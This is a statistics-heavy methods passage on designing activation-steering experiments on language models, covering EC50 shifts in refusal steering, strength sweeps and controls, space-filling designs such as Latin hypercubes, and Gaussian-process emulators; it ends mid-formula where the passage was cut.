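A study that uses only one strength can get the direction of a comparison wrong. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered six models to refuse requests more often or less often, both in ordinary chat and in an agent set-up where the model works in steps and calls tools. The usual summary is the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. For Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio ran from 0.067 to 1.108 as the strength rose, so steering seems about 15 times weaker in the agent setting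 at one strength and 11% stronger at another. In all five cases where Pinto calculated the ratio over a range of strengths, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others.

Much of this can happen just because one curve lies to the right of the other. Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve with four adjustable numbers (starting level, final level, steepness and midpoint) in each setting. For Llama, the midpoint, which is the strength at which the effect is halfway between its starting and final levels, was 4.84 in chat and 5.85 in the agent setting. If both curves had the form $1/(1+e^{-(\alpha-m)})$ with those midpoints m, the ratio would be 0.40 at strength 3, 0.55 at strength 5 and 0.97 at strength 9. A shift alone can't push the ratio above 1, so the real curves must also differ in shape, and Pinto's tests reject a pure shift in three of the five cases.

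Pinto recommends reporting the distance between the midpoints:

$$dEC_{50} = m_{\text{agent}} - m_{\text{chat}}$$

EC50, a term from pharmacology, is the dose that gives half the maximum effect. For Llama, the EC50 is 1.01 higher in the agent setting than in chat (95% interval 0.78 to 1.27), so the agent setting needs somewhat stronger steering. It is lower in the agent setting for the other two models, by 12.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, steered towards refusal, and by 886 for Gemma-3-12B. These two differences are so far apart only because the models' activations have different scales. In both models, the agent setting reaches half its effect at about 62% of the strength needed in chat, so comparisons between models should use the ratio of EC50s.

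The midpoint is a better summary than the ratio of effects because it uses the whole curve. But the evidence for shifts in both directions is thin, because only Llama shows a clear positive shift, and its interval extends slightly below zero if the fit excludes strengths above Pinto's validity limit. Also, only the chat prompt included an instruction to comply, so the agent format may not be the only cause of the shifts.

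Before fitting a midpoint, Pinto requires each of the two settings to have at least five strengths that span at least a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the midpoint. Only one of the 25 pairs of curves measured in an earlier study met this rule. A pair that nearly met it shows why the rule is necessary but not sufficient. Steering Llama away from refusing lowered its refusal rate from 0.72 at strength 4 to zero at strength 8, and the rate stayed at zero at 12, 16 and 32. The agent setting had one strength too few, but adding another above 8 would have met the rule without revealing anything about the drop. Both midpoints lie somewhere between 4 and 8, so the shift between settings could be almost 4 in either direction.

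A fit can also go wrong when the sweep extends too far. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B towards refusal in the agent setting, the measured effect was 0.995 at strength 30 and −0.005 at strength 43. At 43, only 2 of 200 answers were coherent enough to count. The fitting program couldn't calculate an uncertainty for that point and substituted the smallest value it allowed, which gave the least reliable measurement the most weight. The fitted curve was inverted and put the midpoint at 37.1, a shift of +20.4.

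Using the point where the raw data cross 0.5 gives −3.6 instead. Pinto excludes the case rather than correcting the value to −3.6, because the data don't determine even the sign of the shift. Comparing the fitted midpoint with the raw crossing takes a minute. In Pinto's eight cases, they differed in sign only in the two cases that had already failed the validity check.

### Setting the range and spacing

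The range of strengths should start with small pushes and extend until the text begins to break down. Finding that range requires a short pilot at each layer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used the same multipliers, from 0 to 20, at several layers of Gemma-2-2B. The actual push was about 2.5 times larger at layer 24 than at layer 22, and so much of the text collapsed at layer 24 that they left it out of their main analysis.

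Positive and negative strengths need separate limits. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), coherence collapsed at smaller strengths and more steeply when researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. This held for all six traits in both models they tested.

Testing only up to a low maximum strength can also make the average strength needed look too small. Khan and colleagues looked for the smallest strength at which each sparse-autoencoder feature raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 features did not do so at any strength tested. The mean for the other 54 was 4.83, but if the 46 need more than 20, the mean for all 100 is above 11.8. The 46 features should be reported as "more than 20", not as missing data.

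When strength has no fixed upper limit, multiplying each tested strength by a constant factor to get the next is more efficient than adding a constant amount. Eight strengths, each double the last, cover 1% to 128% of the typical activation length, and testing both signs and zero takes 17 strengths. Once this coarse sweep has located the change in output, the researcher can test five strengths around it, each about 1.41 times the last. For a midpoint near 5, these would be 2.5, 3.5, 5, 7.1 and 10, which just meets Pinto's rule.

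Whether five are enough depends on how steep the response is. If it follows $\alpha^k/(\alpha^k + m^k)$, it climbs from 10% to 90% of its full height while the strength grows by a factor of

$$81^{1/k}$$

This factor is 3 for k = 4, which puts three of the five strengths on the slope, and 1.55 for k = 10, which puts only the middle one there. A sensible extra requirement is to have at least three strengths on the slope. If there are fewer, the next runs should use strengths inside the gap where the output changed, and repeatedly halving that gap narrows it quickly.

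Evenly spaced steps make more sense for blends between two fixed activations, since both ends are known and the jump could be anywhere between them. Janiak and colleagues used 50 values spaced 0.02 apart, so about three fall within a jump 0.06 wide.

### Controls and coherence at every strength

Any large enough change to the activations changes the output, so a sweep over strengths should include random directions of the same length. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at strength 16 and by 7.8 at strength 32. At those strengths, the learned direction raised it by 24 and 34 points relative to the random one. A control run only at a low strength would have missed the random direction's effect.

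Several random directions make a better control than one, because a single draw may be unusual. Pinto used at least five in each case. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also used five, with fixed random seeds. Its standardised effect for the original answer format varied only from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on which direction served as the control.

A steering vector can have a larger effect than a random direction without being specific to its task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.544 in Qwen, against 0.175 for a random direction, but three structured comparison vectors of the same length scored between 0.612 and 0.665. In Llama, the intended vector scored 0.824 and no comparison exceeded 0.085.

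*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) explains why the choice of control matters. Vectors built from instructions share any general effects of instructions, but a random vector has none of these effects. A good set of controls therefore includes at least one vector learned for a competing target. Another option is to shuffle the labels on the vector's training examples and rebuild it by the same method, as *How Far Can You Steer?* did.

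Coherence needs its own curve, measured at the same strengths as the behaviour. Khan and colleagues flagged an output as broken if it had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or was very improbable under the unsteered model. These checks take little compute and are easy to automate. But they then deleted the flagged outputs, about 24% of the total at layer 20, and deleting broken outputs can make an intervention look successful when coherence has collapsed. In Pinto's OLMo case, only 23% of the agent answers at strength 30 were coherent. The effect of 0.995 applies only to those answers, and coherent refusals can't have made up more than 23% of all answers. Reporting the share of outputs that are coherent, along with the share that are coherent and show the behaviour, avoids this problem.

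It is fairer to compare two steering methods at strengths where their outputs are equally coherent than to give both the same coefficient. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the strengths at which each method's outputs come close to a target level of coherence, then estimates the method's trait score at exactly that level.

A model can also lose ability while its text stays fluent. *How Far Can You Steer?* tested nine strengths from −2 to 2 on four models and allowed only those that kept the loss of accuracy on three standard benchmarks within a set limit, even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. It then took the allowed strength that changed behaviour most and tested it on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen nonzero settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% with a limit of 3 points. A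 strength that only just passes one set of tests will often fail the next, so it needs testing on new inputs before anyone relies on it.

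## Spreading the tests over the whole region

A sweep shows how the network responds to one direction on a set of prompts. Most claims also cover other directions and other kinds of prompt, and there are soon too many combinations to test them all. A space-filling design spreads the tested combinations over the whole region, without using earlier results to choose them. Statisticians developed these designs for computer experiments, in which they can run a slow simulation only a limited number of times and know little beforehand about how its inputs affect its output.

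Most of this work assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input, so repeating a run adds no information (Lin and Tang, 2014, *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*). A network's logits for a fixed prompt fit this assumption, but sampled text can vary between runs, so a study that scores written answers may need several samples for each combination.

### Fill distance and the cost of a grid

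With several variables, the fill distance (from the region's worst-covered point to its nearest test) is

$$h = \max_{x \in \Omega}\ \min_{i}\ \lVert x - x_i\rVert$$

Ω is the region and the x_i are the tested points, with every variable rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Every point in Ω lies within h of some tested point. So if the explanation fails everywhere within a distance r of some point in Ω, and r is larger than h, at least one test must fail.

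In the made-up network, the explanation fails when the inserted value u exceeds 0.8 and the prompt feature c exceeds 0.75. Suppose the researcher divides the square of possible combinations into five columns and four rows and tests the centre of each cell. The points farthest from any test are the corners of the cells, so h is √(0.1² + 0.125²) = 0.16. The explanation fails at every point of the square within 0.2 of the square's top right corner. Because h is less than 0.2, at least one of the 20 tests must reveal the failure, and the test at u = 0.9 and c = 0.875 does.

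The guarantee is weak for long, thin failure regions, which contain only small balls. It also becomes very expensive as variables are added. A grid with k values of each of d variables has a fill distance of √d/(2k), so keeping h at 0.16 takes the following numbers of runs:

| Variables | Values of each | Runs in the grid | Minimum for any design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 13 |
| 5 | 7 | 16,807 | about 1,800 |
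| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | about 36 million |

The last column follows from volume, because the balls of radius h around the tests have to cover the whole box. A better design can therefore need far fewer tests than the grid and still need too many to run. Lin and Tang call good coverage of a high-dimensional region with few points "a very ambitious, if not hopeless, undertaking", and recommend designs that cover a few variables at a time. This is another reason to vary only two or three directions.

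Grids also waste runs when some variables don't affect the output. If the output depends only on u, the 20 tests in the 5-by-4 grid cover just five values of u, each four times.

### Latin hypercubes

A Latin hypercube avoids this repetition. For n runs, the researcher divides the range of each variable into n equal intervals and uses each interval exactly once. The steps for four runs and two variables are:

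1. List the intervals of u in order: 1, 2, 3, 4.
2. Shuffle the intervals of c, for example into 2, 4, 1, 3.
3. Pair the two lists: (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 1), (4, 3).
4. Pick a point in each pair of intervals. The midpoints are (0.125, 0.375), (0.375, 0.875), (0.625, 0.125) and (0.875, 0.625).

Each additional variable needs only another shuffled list, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the number of variables. For a random design, step 4 uses a random position inside each interval instead of the midpoint.

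Latin hypercubes also make averages more precise. Lin and Tang give the variance of the average output, for large n, as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) \approx \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{Var}[f] - \sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}[f_j]\Big)$$

where f is the output and f_j is the part of it that depends on variable j alone. Random sampling has the same formula without the sum. The gain is therefore largest when the variables act separately. In the made-up network, failure depends on u and c together, and a 20-run Latin hypercube reduces the variance of the estimated failure rate by about a third.

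A shuffle can also cover the square poorly. If step 2 leaves the intervals of c in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, all four tests lie on a diagonal and two corners of the square are empty. With four tests, one shuffle in twelve puts them all on one of the two diagonals. With ten tests, this is extremely rare. The textbook chapter *Space-filling Design* describes a search that drew about 4.5 million designs before finding one that was roughly diagonal. But milder clumps and gaps are common.

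### Maximin and minimax designs

Two criteria measure the spacing of the points directly. A maximin design makes the two closest tests as far apart as possible, and a minimax design makes the fill distance as small as possible:

$$\text{maximin: } \max_{X}\ \min_{i<j}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{minimax: } \min_{X}\ \max_{x\in\Omega}\ \min_i \lVert x - x_i\rVert$$

The two can favour very different designs, even with four tests on a square:

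| Four tests | Values of each variable | Closest pair | Fill distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners of the square (maximin) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Centres of a 2-by-2 grid (minimax) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Latin hypercube built above | 4 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Diagonal Latin hypercube | 4 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

The maximin design puts every test in a corner and leaves the middle of the square empty. Larger maximin designs also push many points to the edges, and the ten-point example in *Space-filling Design* has only three or four clearly different values of each variable. Minimax is better than maximin for finding failures because it controls the fill distance. But it is much harder to optimise, because every candidate design requires a search for its worst-covered point.

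A common compromise is to choose a Latin hypercube with a large distance between its closest points. This keeps n different values of each variable and rules out designs whose points lie along a diagonal. The four-point design above is a good example, since its fill distance is only slightly larger than the smallest possible.

### Low-discrepancy sequences

Another way to measure evenness is to count points in boxes. The star discrepancy compares the share of tests in a box with the box's volume, over all boxes that start at the origin, and takes the largest gap:

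$$D^* = \max_{y}\ \left|\frac{\#\{x_i \in [0, y)\}}{n} - \mathrm{Vol}\,[0, y)\right|$$

If D\* is small, the average over the tests is close to the average over the region. The two averages differ by at most D\* times a measure of how much the output varies.

A low-discrepancy sequence keeps D\* small as points are added. The Halton sequence sets the first variable by writing the run number in binary and placing its digits in reverse order after the binary point. Runs 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100 in binary, so they become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, which are 0.5, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.125 in decimal. The second variable is set the same way in base 3, which gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and 4/9. Each new point tends to land in a gap left by earlier ones, and the researcher can stop or continue at any time.

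When n evenly spread runs are used to estimate an average over d variables, Damblin, Couplet and Iooss (2013), in *Numerical studies of space filling designs*, give an error that shrinks like (log n)^d/n, compared with 1/√n for random sampling. The first rate is much faster when d is small. With ten variables and 1,000 runs, however, (log n)^d/n is about 250,000, so the formula gives no useful guarantee. Damblin and colleagues note that in practice the advantage disappears when there are many variables.

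### Covering every pair of variables

Often only a few of the variables affect the output, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A design's points should therefore be well spread over any small subset of the variables. Ordinary Latin hypercubes ensure this for each variable alone but not for pairs.

One solution starts from an orthogonal array, a table in which every pair of columns contains every combination of levels equally often. Lin and Tang show a design with nine runs and four variables. Dividing each variable's range into thirds gives nine cells for any two variables, and each cell contains exactly one run. A full grid with three values of each variable would take 81 runs.

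Another solution, called MaxPro, penalises any two tests that are close in even one variable. It minimises

$$\sum_{i<j}\ \frac{1}{\prod_{l=1}^{d}(x_{il} - x_{jl})^2}$$

where x_il is the value of variable l in test i. If two tests nearly share a value of any variable, the product is close to zero and the penalty is huge.

Deng, Kang and Lin (2025), in *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, compared several kinds of optimised design on test functions with three to nine variables. They fitted an emulator to the results from each design and measured how well it predicted new points. No design was consistently best, and the designs differed much more in computing time than in accuracy. Choosing the best of 100 designs with 200 runs and nine variables took 28 minutes for maximin Latin hypercubes, but under a minute for Latin hypercubes optimised to spread points evenly over every pair of variables.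 These faster designs are a sensible default for a study with several directions.

### Twenty tests on the made-up network

How well a design works depends on where the failure is. The table gives the chance that 20 tests miss the original failure region, and the chance that they miss a failure region of the same area that is instead a narrow strip, covering every point where u exceeds 0.95.

| Design | Misses the corner | Misses the strip |
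|---|---|---|
| Independent random points | 36% | 36% |
| Random Latin hypercube | 28% | 0% |
| Centres of a 5-by-4 grid | 0% | 100% |
| First 20 Halton points | 100% | 100% |

Random points do equally well on both because only the area matters. In the Latin hypercube, exactly four tests have u above 0.8 and exactly five have c above 0.75. The design misses the corner when all four of the high-u tests have one of the other 15 values of c:

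$$\frac{\binom{15}{4}}{\binom{20}{4}} = \frac{1365}{4845} = 0.28$$

The Latin hypercube can't miss the strip, because one test always has u between 0.95 and 1. The grid always misses the strip, because it never tests u above 0.9. It succeeds on the failing corner largely because its cells match the corner in size and shape. The Halton points tested miss both regions, but continuing the sequence would hit the corner at the 23rd point and the strip at the 31st. Researchers usually don't know the shape of the failure, so they should prefer a Latin hypercube with well-separated points to a coarse grid.

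### Choosing prompts that already exist

A researcher can set u to any number but can't write a prompt to have exactly c = 0.83. In practice, they can collect a large pool of prompts, describe each by a few numbers, and choose a subset whose values are spread out. These numbers can be features of the text or the main components of the prompt's activation at the layer under test.

The simplest method dates from 1969. Shang (2022), in *Space-Filling Designed Sampling from Databases*, describes it under the name CADEX. It starts with the two candidates that are farthest apart, then repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from everything already chosen:

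$$p_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{p \notin S}\ \min_{s \in S}\ \lVert p - s\rVert$$

where S is the set chosen so far. *AgilePruner* (2026) describes almost the same rule, farthest point sampling, as a way to choose a varied set of image tokens for a vision-language model.

Suppose the pool has nine prompts, with c equal to 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.95. The rule picks 0.05 and 0.95 first and then 0.45. Only the prompt at 0.95 can reveal the failure, and a random choice of three prompts would include it only a third of the time. The rule also measures coverage. The next candidate would be 0.15 away from its nearest chosen prompt, so every prompt in the pool is within 0.15 of a tested one.

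The pool itself may have gaps, though. A new prompt with c = 0.70 would be 0.25 from the nearest test. The researcher can write prompts to fill such a gap, or exclude that range from the claim.

The same rule works for activations. With many variables, placing points evenly in a box and deleting the unnatural ones leaves too few tests. Choosing from saved activations avoids this problem. Shang's methods, which add points one at a time, were tested on ordinary boxes. For every number of runs, they covered the region better than Latin hypercubes optimised for that number, so a researcher doesn't have to fix the number of runs beforehand.

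Farthest-point selection picks outliers first, which is a serious weakness. In a pool of real prompts, these may be garbled text or a stray foreign-language entry. Clustering is less sensitive to outliers. *PromptAL* (2025), a method for deciding which texts people should label, groups texts by a hidden-state vector into as many clusters as there are texts to select. It also scores each text by its average distance to the nearest texts already in the training set. Whatever the method, someone should read the chosen prompts before running anything.

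Features with separate categories, such as templates, need a different design. Deng and colleagues describe sliced designs, in which each category has its own well-spread set of values and the combined sets cover the range more finely. For strengths from 0 to 8, one template could use 0.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 7.5 and another 1.5, 2.5, 5.5 and 6.5. Each template then has one strength in every quarter of the range, and the two together have one in every eighth.

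None of this helps with a feature the researcher left out. For example, prompts spread evenly by length may all be informal. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in a method that groups hidden states by their responses to a set of operations. The method treats two states as the same if they differ only under an operation outside the set.

### Covering pairs of base and source inputs

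An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source, so 1,000 prompts make a million ordered pairs. Borrowing from Latin hypercube sampling, a researcher can run just 1,000 of these pairs by listing the prompts as bases and shuffling the list to get the sources. Every prompt then appears once in each role. If the prompts are split evenly among five templates, there are 25 combinations of base template and source template, and the researcher can arrange the shuffle so that each occurs 40 times.

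Pairs should also be spread over the values of the variable under test. In the network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9, the sum of the first two ranges from 0 to 18, but random inputs rarely produce the extremes. Only 1% have a sum of 18, so a set of 100 random sources has a 37% chance of missing that value. Choosing sources so that all 19 sums occur about equally often takes no extra runs. It also helps to limit pairs in which base and source have the same sum, because the explanation predicts no change for them. These make up 6.7% of random pairs.

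### Dividing 1,000 runs between prompts and values

A researcher with 1,000 runs could test 1,000 prompts at one value each, or 20 prompts at 50 values each. If the m prompts and the k values for each prompt are random draws, the error variance of the overall average is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}$$

where σ_b² is the variance between prompts (of their average outputs) and σ_w² is the variance within a prompt as the value changes. The second term depends only on the total number of runs, so extra values per prompt can't reduce the first. With both variances equal to 1:

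| Prompts | Values per prompt | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.055 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.006 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.051 | 0.226 |

The standard error is five times larger with 20 prompts than with 1,000, and the smaller set is also more likely to miss exceptions.

Testing 50 values on each of the 20 prompts gives a detailed response curve for each prompt. A researcher can see where the output jumps, whether it falls again at high strength, and whether these points differ between prompts. Testing one value per prompt can't show any of this, because a curve fitted to all 1,000 results mixes differences between prompts with the effect of the value.

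Two values per prompt are enough to measure how much prompts differ. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) studies estimators that run each setting of some inputs twice, drawing new values of the other inputs each time. If each prompt is run twice in this way, the covariance between the two results estimates σ_b², and the error variance rises only from 0.002 to 0.003. The paper also replaces the random draws with Latin hypercubes.

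If each new prompt has its own cost, for example because a person has to write and check it, more values per prompt become worthwhile. The best number is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{prompt}}}{C_{\text{run}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

where the C's are the costs of a prompt and of a run. With equal variances and a prompt that costs as much as 25 runs, k is 5.

For most claims about both prompts and intervention strengths, a mixture of tests works better than covering only many prompts or only many strengths. To see how widely the claim holds, a researcher could test 800 prompts at one strength each, with the strengths chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. Testing another 20 prompts at ten strengths each would show how the effect changes with strength.

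### The case for random sampling

The average of independent random tests is an unbiased estimate of the average for the population they come from, and the usual confidence interval is valid for reasonably large samples. With 1,000 random tests, an estimate of the made-up network's 5% failure rate would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, however many variables there are. Random prompts also vary in features that nobody thought to list, in the proportions in which those features occur.

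A deliberately spread-out subset of prompts lacks these properties. It contains too many unusual prompts, so an average over it doesn't describe any real population. Weighting each chosen prompt by the number of prompts in the pool that are closer to it than to any other chosen prompt reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

Randomised designs keep unbiased averages over the region while spreading the tests. A random Latin hypercube does this, because each test on its own is equally likely to fall anywhere. So does a shifted lattice, which *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) uses to draw varied answers from a language model:

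$$x_i = \left(\frac{i-1}{n} + \Delta\right) \bmod 1$$

The researcher spaces the points evenly and shifts them all by the same random amount Δ. Points that pass one end re-enter at the other. If the researcher shifts the 5-by-4 grid this way, using separate random shifts for u and c, exactly one test always lands in the failing corner, so the estimated failure rate is always 5%. For the strip, the estimate is 20% a quarter of the time and 0% otherwise, which is correct on average but very imprecise.

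The simple confidence interval no longer applies, because the tests within a design depend on one another. The standard solution is to run several independent designs, such as ten Latin hypercubes of 100 runs each, and calculate the interval from their ten averages. However, each small design covers the region less finely than one large design would.

Optimising a random design can bring the bias back. Vořechovský and Mašek (2026), in *Uniform maximum projection designs for computer experiments*, generated 10,000 MaxPro designs from random starting points and counted where the tests fell. Corners received too few tests, and some parts of the region received none in any design. Such a design would be a poor choice for the made-up network, which fails in a corner. To correct the bias, they measure distance as if opposite edges were joined, so that a difference of 0.9 in one variable counts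 as 0.1. This treats edges and corners like the rest of the region, and in their experiments the averages were unbiased.

Random prompts with Latin hypercube values are the safest choice for claims about an average over real prompts, while a spread-out subset is better for finding failures. A study with both aims can run two separate sets of tests and report the average only from the random set.

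### What researchers have tried on activations

The closest precedents come from work on ranking concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, took activations from image classifiers and approximated each as a sum of concept directions with non-negative coefficients. They multiplied every coefficient by its own number between 0 and 1, rebuilt the activation and ran the rest of the network. The multipliers came from quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, the general name for methods that use low-discrepancy points. The score of concept i is its total Sobol index:

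$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here Y is the output and M_{∼i} is all the multipliers except the i-th. The index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if only multiplier i could vary. It includes interactions between multiplier i and the others. For the made-up network, with Y equal to 1 where the explanation fails, the index is 0.84 for u and 0.79 for c. These sum to more than 1 because each includes the joint effect of u and c.

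In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in the order of these scores lowered the network's output faster than removing them in the order of an older gradient-based ranking. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the last layer of text classifiers, again with low-discrepancy multipliers. Both studies show that such designs work on activations in several dimensions at once. But both aimed to rank concepts, and the multipliers only shrink a concept, so they don't test values above those the input produces.

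*Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) used Sobol sequences, another low-discrepancy method, to choose changes to the input image and measured the effect on single neurons. It did not intervene on activations.

Steering studies mostly use one-dimensional grids. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) set sparse-autoencoder features to ten evenly spaced values, ranging from minus the largest observed magnitude to plus that magnitude. In a small model trained on simple English grammar, changing a feature that tracked adjectives had essentially no visible effect at any value, which is stronger evidence against a causal role than finding no effect at a single value. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tries 20 evenly spaced strengths and *LocUS* (2026) tries ten, but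 both use the grid to pick the best strength for later use. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* uses two dimensions, mapping the regions around activations along an English–Chinese and an English–Greek direction together. The map shows a separate basin for each language, with the largest for English.

None of these studies spread prompts and intervention values jointly, and nobody appears to have tried Latin hypercubes for interventions on a language model's activations. The methods for choosing strengths should carry over directly, since a strength is an ordinary number. For prompts, it is unclear whether two with similar activations tend to pass or fail together. A researcher can check this after a first round of tests by plotting the difference in error between pairs of prompts against the distance between their activations. If close pairs differ in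 error as much as distant ones, that distance doesn't indicate how well the prompts cover the region, and choosing prompts at random is better.

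## Predicting untested interventions with an emulator

Even well-spread tests leave almost every combination of prompt and intervention value untested. An emulator is a statistical model, fitted to the tested results, that predicts the result at every other point in the region and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. *Chapter 1 Historical Perspective* traces the idea to physics and engineering, where simulations became so slow that people fitted a faster model to a limited number of runs and used it instead of running more.

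Many interventions on a language model run much faster than those simulations, so an emulator isn't always worth building. If a researcher can measure 50 logit differences per second, 100,000 tests take 33 minutes, and running them all is simpler and safer. If the model has to write an answer for each test and a judge has to grade it, at ten seconds per test, 100,000 tests take more than 11 days, and an emulator based on a few hundred graded answers becomes attractive.

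### The kernel and the predictions

The usual emulator is a Gaussian process. It treats the outputs at any set of points as jointly normal, with a stronger correlation between points that are closer together. Let w be a point in the region, meaning the intervention values together with any prompt features. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the outputs at two points. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

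$$k(w, w') = \tau^2 \exp\left(-\sum_j \frac{(w_j - w'_j)^2}{2\ell_j^2}\right)$$

Here τ² is the variance of the output before any tests, and ℓ_j is the length-scale of variable j, which sets how quickly the correlation between outputs falls along that variable. The correlation is 0.61 between outputs one length-scale apart, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three.

*Chapter 5 Gaussian Process Regression* derives the prediction from the standard formula for a normal distribution when some of its values are known. With prior mean m and noise variance σ², the predictive mean and variance are

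$$\mu(w) = m + k_w^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y - m), \qquad s^2(w) = k(w,w) - k_w^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_w$$

where y holds the measured outputs, k_w holds the covariances between the new point and each test, and K holds the covariances among the tests. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap, so that two tests in nearly the same place don't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose a researcher has measured outputs of 0 at strength 0 and 1 at strength 1, without noise, and wants to predict the output at strength 0.5. The length-scale is 0.5, the prior mean is 0 and the prior variance is 1.

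1. The two tests are one unit apart, so their covariance is e⁻² = 0.135.
2. The midpoint is half a unit from each test, so its covariance with each is e⁻⁰·⁵ = 0.607.
3. Each test gets a weight of 0.607/(1 + 0.135) = 0.534.
4. The predicted output is 0.534 × 0 + 0.534 × 1 = 0.53.
5. The variance is 1 − 2 × 0.607 × 0.534 = 0.352, so the standard deviation is 0.59.

The 95% interval runs from −0.63 to 1.70, so these two tests reveal little about the midpoint. If the output is a probability, much of that interval is impossible, which is one reason to emulate logit differences instead. The result also depends heavily on the length-scale:

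| Length-scale | Prediction at 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

With a length-scale of 0.2, the midpoint is too far from both tests for their results to be informative, so the prediction there stays near the prior mean. Predictions outside the tested range also move toward the prior mean. With a length-scale of 0.5, the prediction at strength 2 is 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.99. An emulator is therefore of little use for extrapolating to stronger steering.

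Researchers usually choose τ, the length-scales and the noise by maximum likelihood, using the values that make the observed outputs most probable. *Chapter 5 Gaussian Process Regression* shows why τ matters with eight points on a sine wave that ranges from −5 to 5. With τ fixed at 1, the predicted curve was almost perfect, but the intervals were too narrow and the true curve fell outside them near the edges. Estimating τ widened the intervals without changing the predicted curve.

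Length-scales are harder to estimate when all the tests are far apart. mogp-emulator's *Thread*, a guide to designing computer experiments, notes this drawback of space-filling designs. A few pairs of tests placed close together help, because they show how much the output changes over short distances.

### Deterministic logits and sampled text

For deterministic outputs such as logits, σ² is 0 and the emulator reproduces every tested result exactly. Deng and colleagues note that people usually add a tiny amount of noise anyway to prevent numerical errors when inverting K.

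If the outputs are measured on sampled text, the emulator needs a noise term that reflects the sampling variance. If each measurement in the example has a noise variance of 0.25, the prediction at the midpoint drops to 0.44 and its standard deviation rises to 0.68. At strength 1, where the measured output was 1, the emulator now predicts 0.80 because the noise term accounts for part of that output.

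The noise variance is rarely the same for every test. If a test samples 20 answers and records the share that are refusals, the variance is p(1 − p)/20, where p is the true refusal rate. This is largest when p is near one half, which is often the most interesting part of the curve, so each test should have its own σ².

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, is deterministic, but its output doesn't vary smoothly with steering strength. A tiny change in strength can change one early token and then the whole answer. A noise term is still useful because it keeps the emulator from fitting each of these jumps as part of the curve.

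### From tests to claims

An emulator can estimate an average effect and its uncertainty. The researcher draws many points from the population of inputs and the intervention distribution, say N = 10,000, and calculates

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu(w_i), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_j s(w_i, w_j)$$

where s(w_i, w_j) is the covariance between two predictions, given the tests. In the two-test example, the average output over strengths 0 to 1 is 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.37. That is less than the 0.59 at the midpoint because points near a test are more certain. The researcher can also change the intervention distribution and recalculate the average without running the network again. That makes it easy to report several distributions, as Asiaee recommends.

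For the share of the region where an explanation fails, it is best to emulate the signed error, which is the output minus the explanation's prediction. If the claim tolerates errors up to ε, the probability of failure at point w is

$$p(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\varepsilon - \mu(w)}{s(w)}\right) + 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon - \mu(w)}{s(w)}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of p over the region is the expected failure share. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and the emulator predicts an error of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05 everywhere. Counting only the points where the predicted error exceeds 0.1 gives a failure share of 0%. The correct expected share is 16%.

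That 16% is itself uncertain. The true share would be very close to 16% if errors at different points were independent, but it would be 0% or 100% if they were perfectly correlated. To measure this uncertainty, researchers can draw several hundred complete surfaces from the emulator's joint distribution over all points, calculate the failure share for each surface, and report the spread.

Sobol indices divide up the variation in the output. The first-order index of variable j is

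$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid w_j]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

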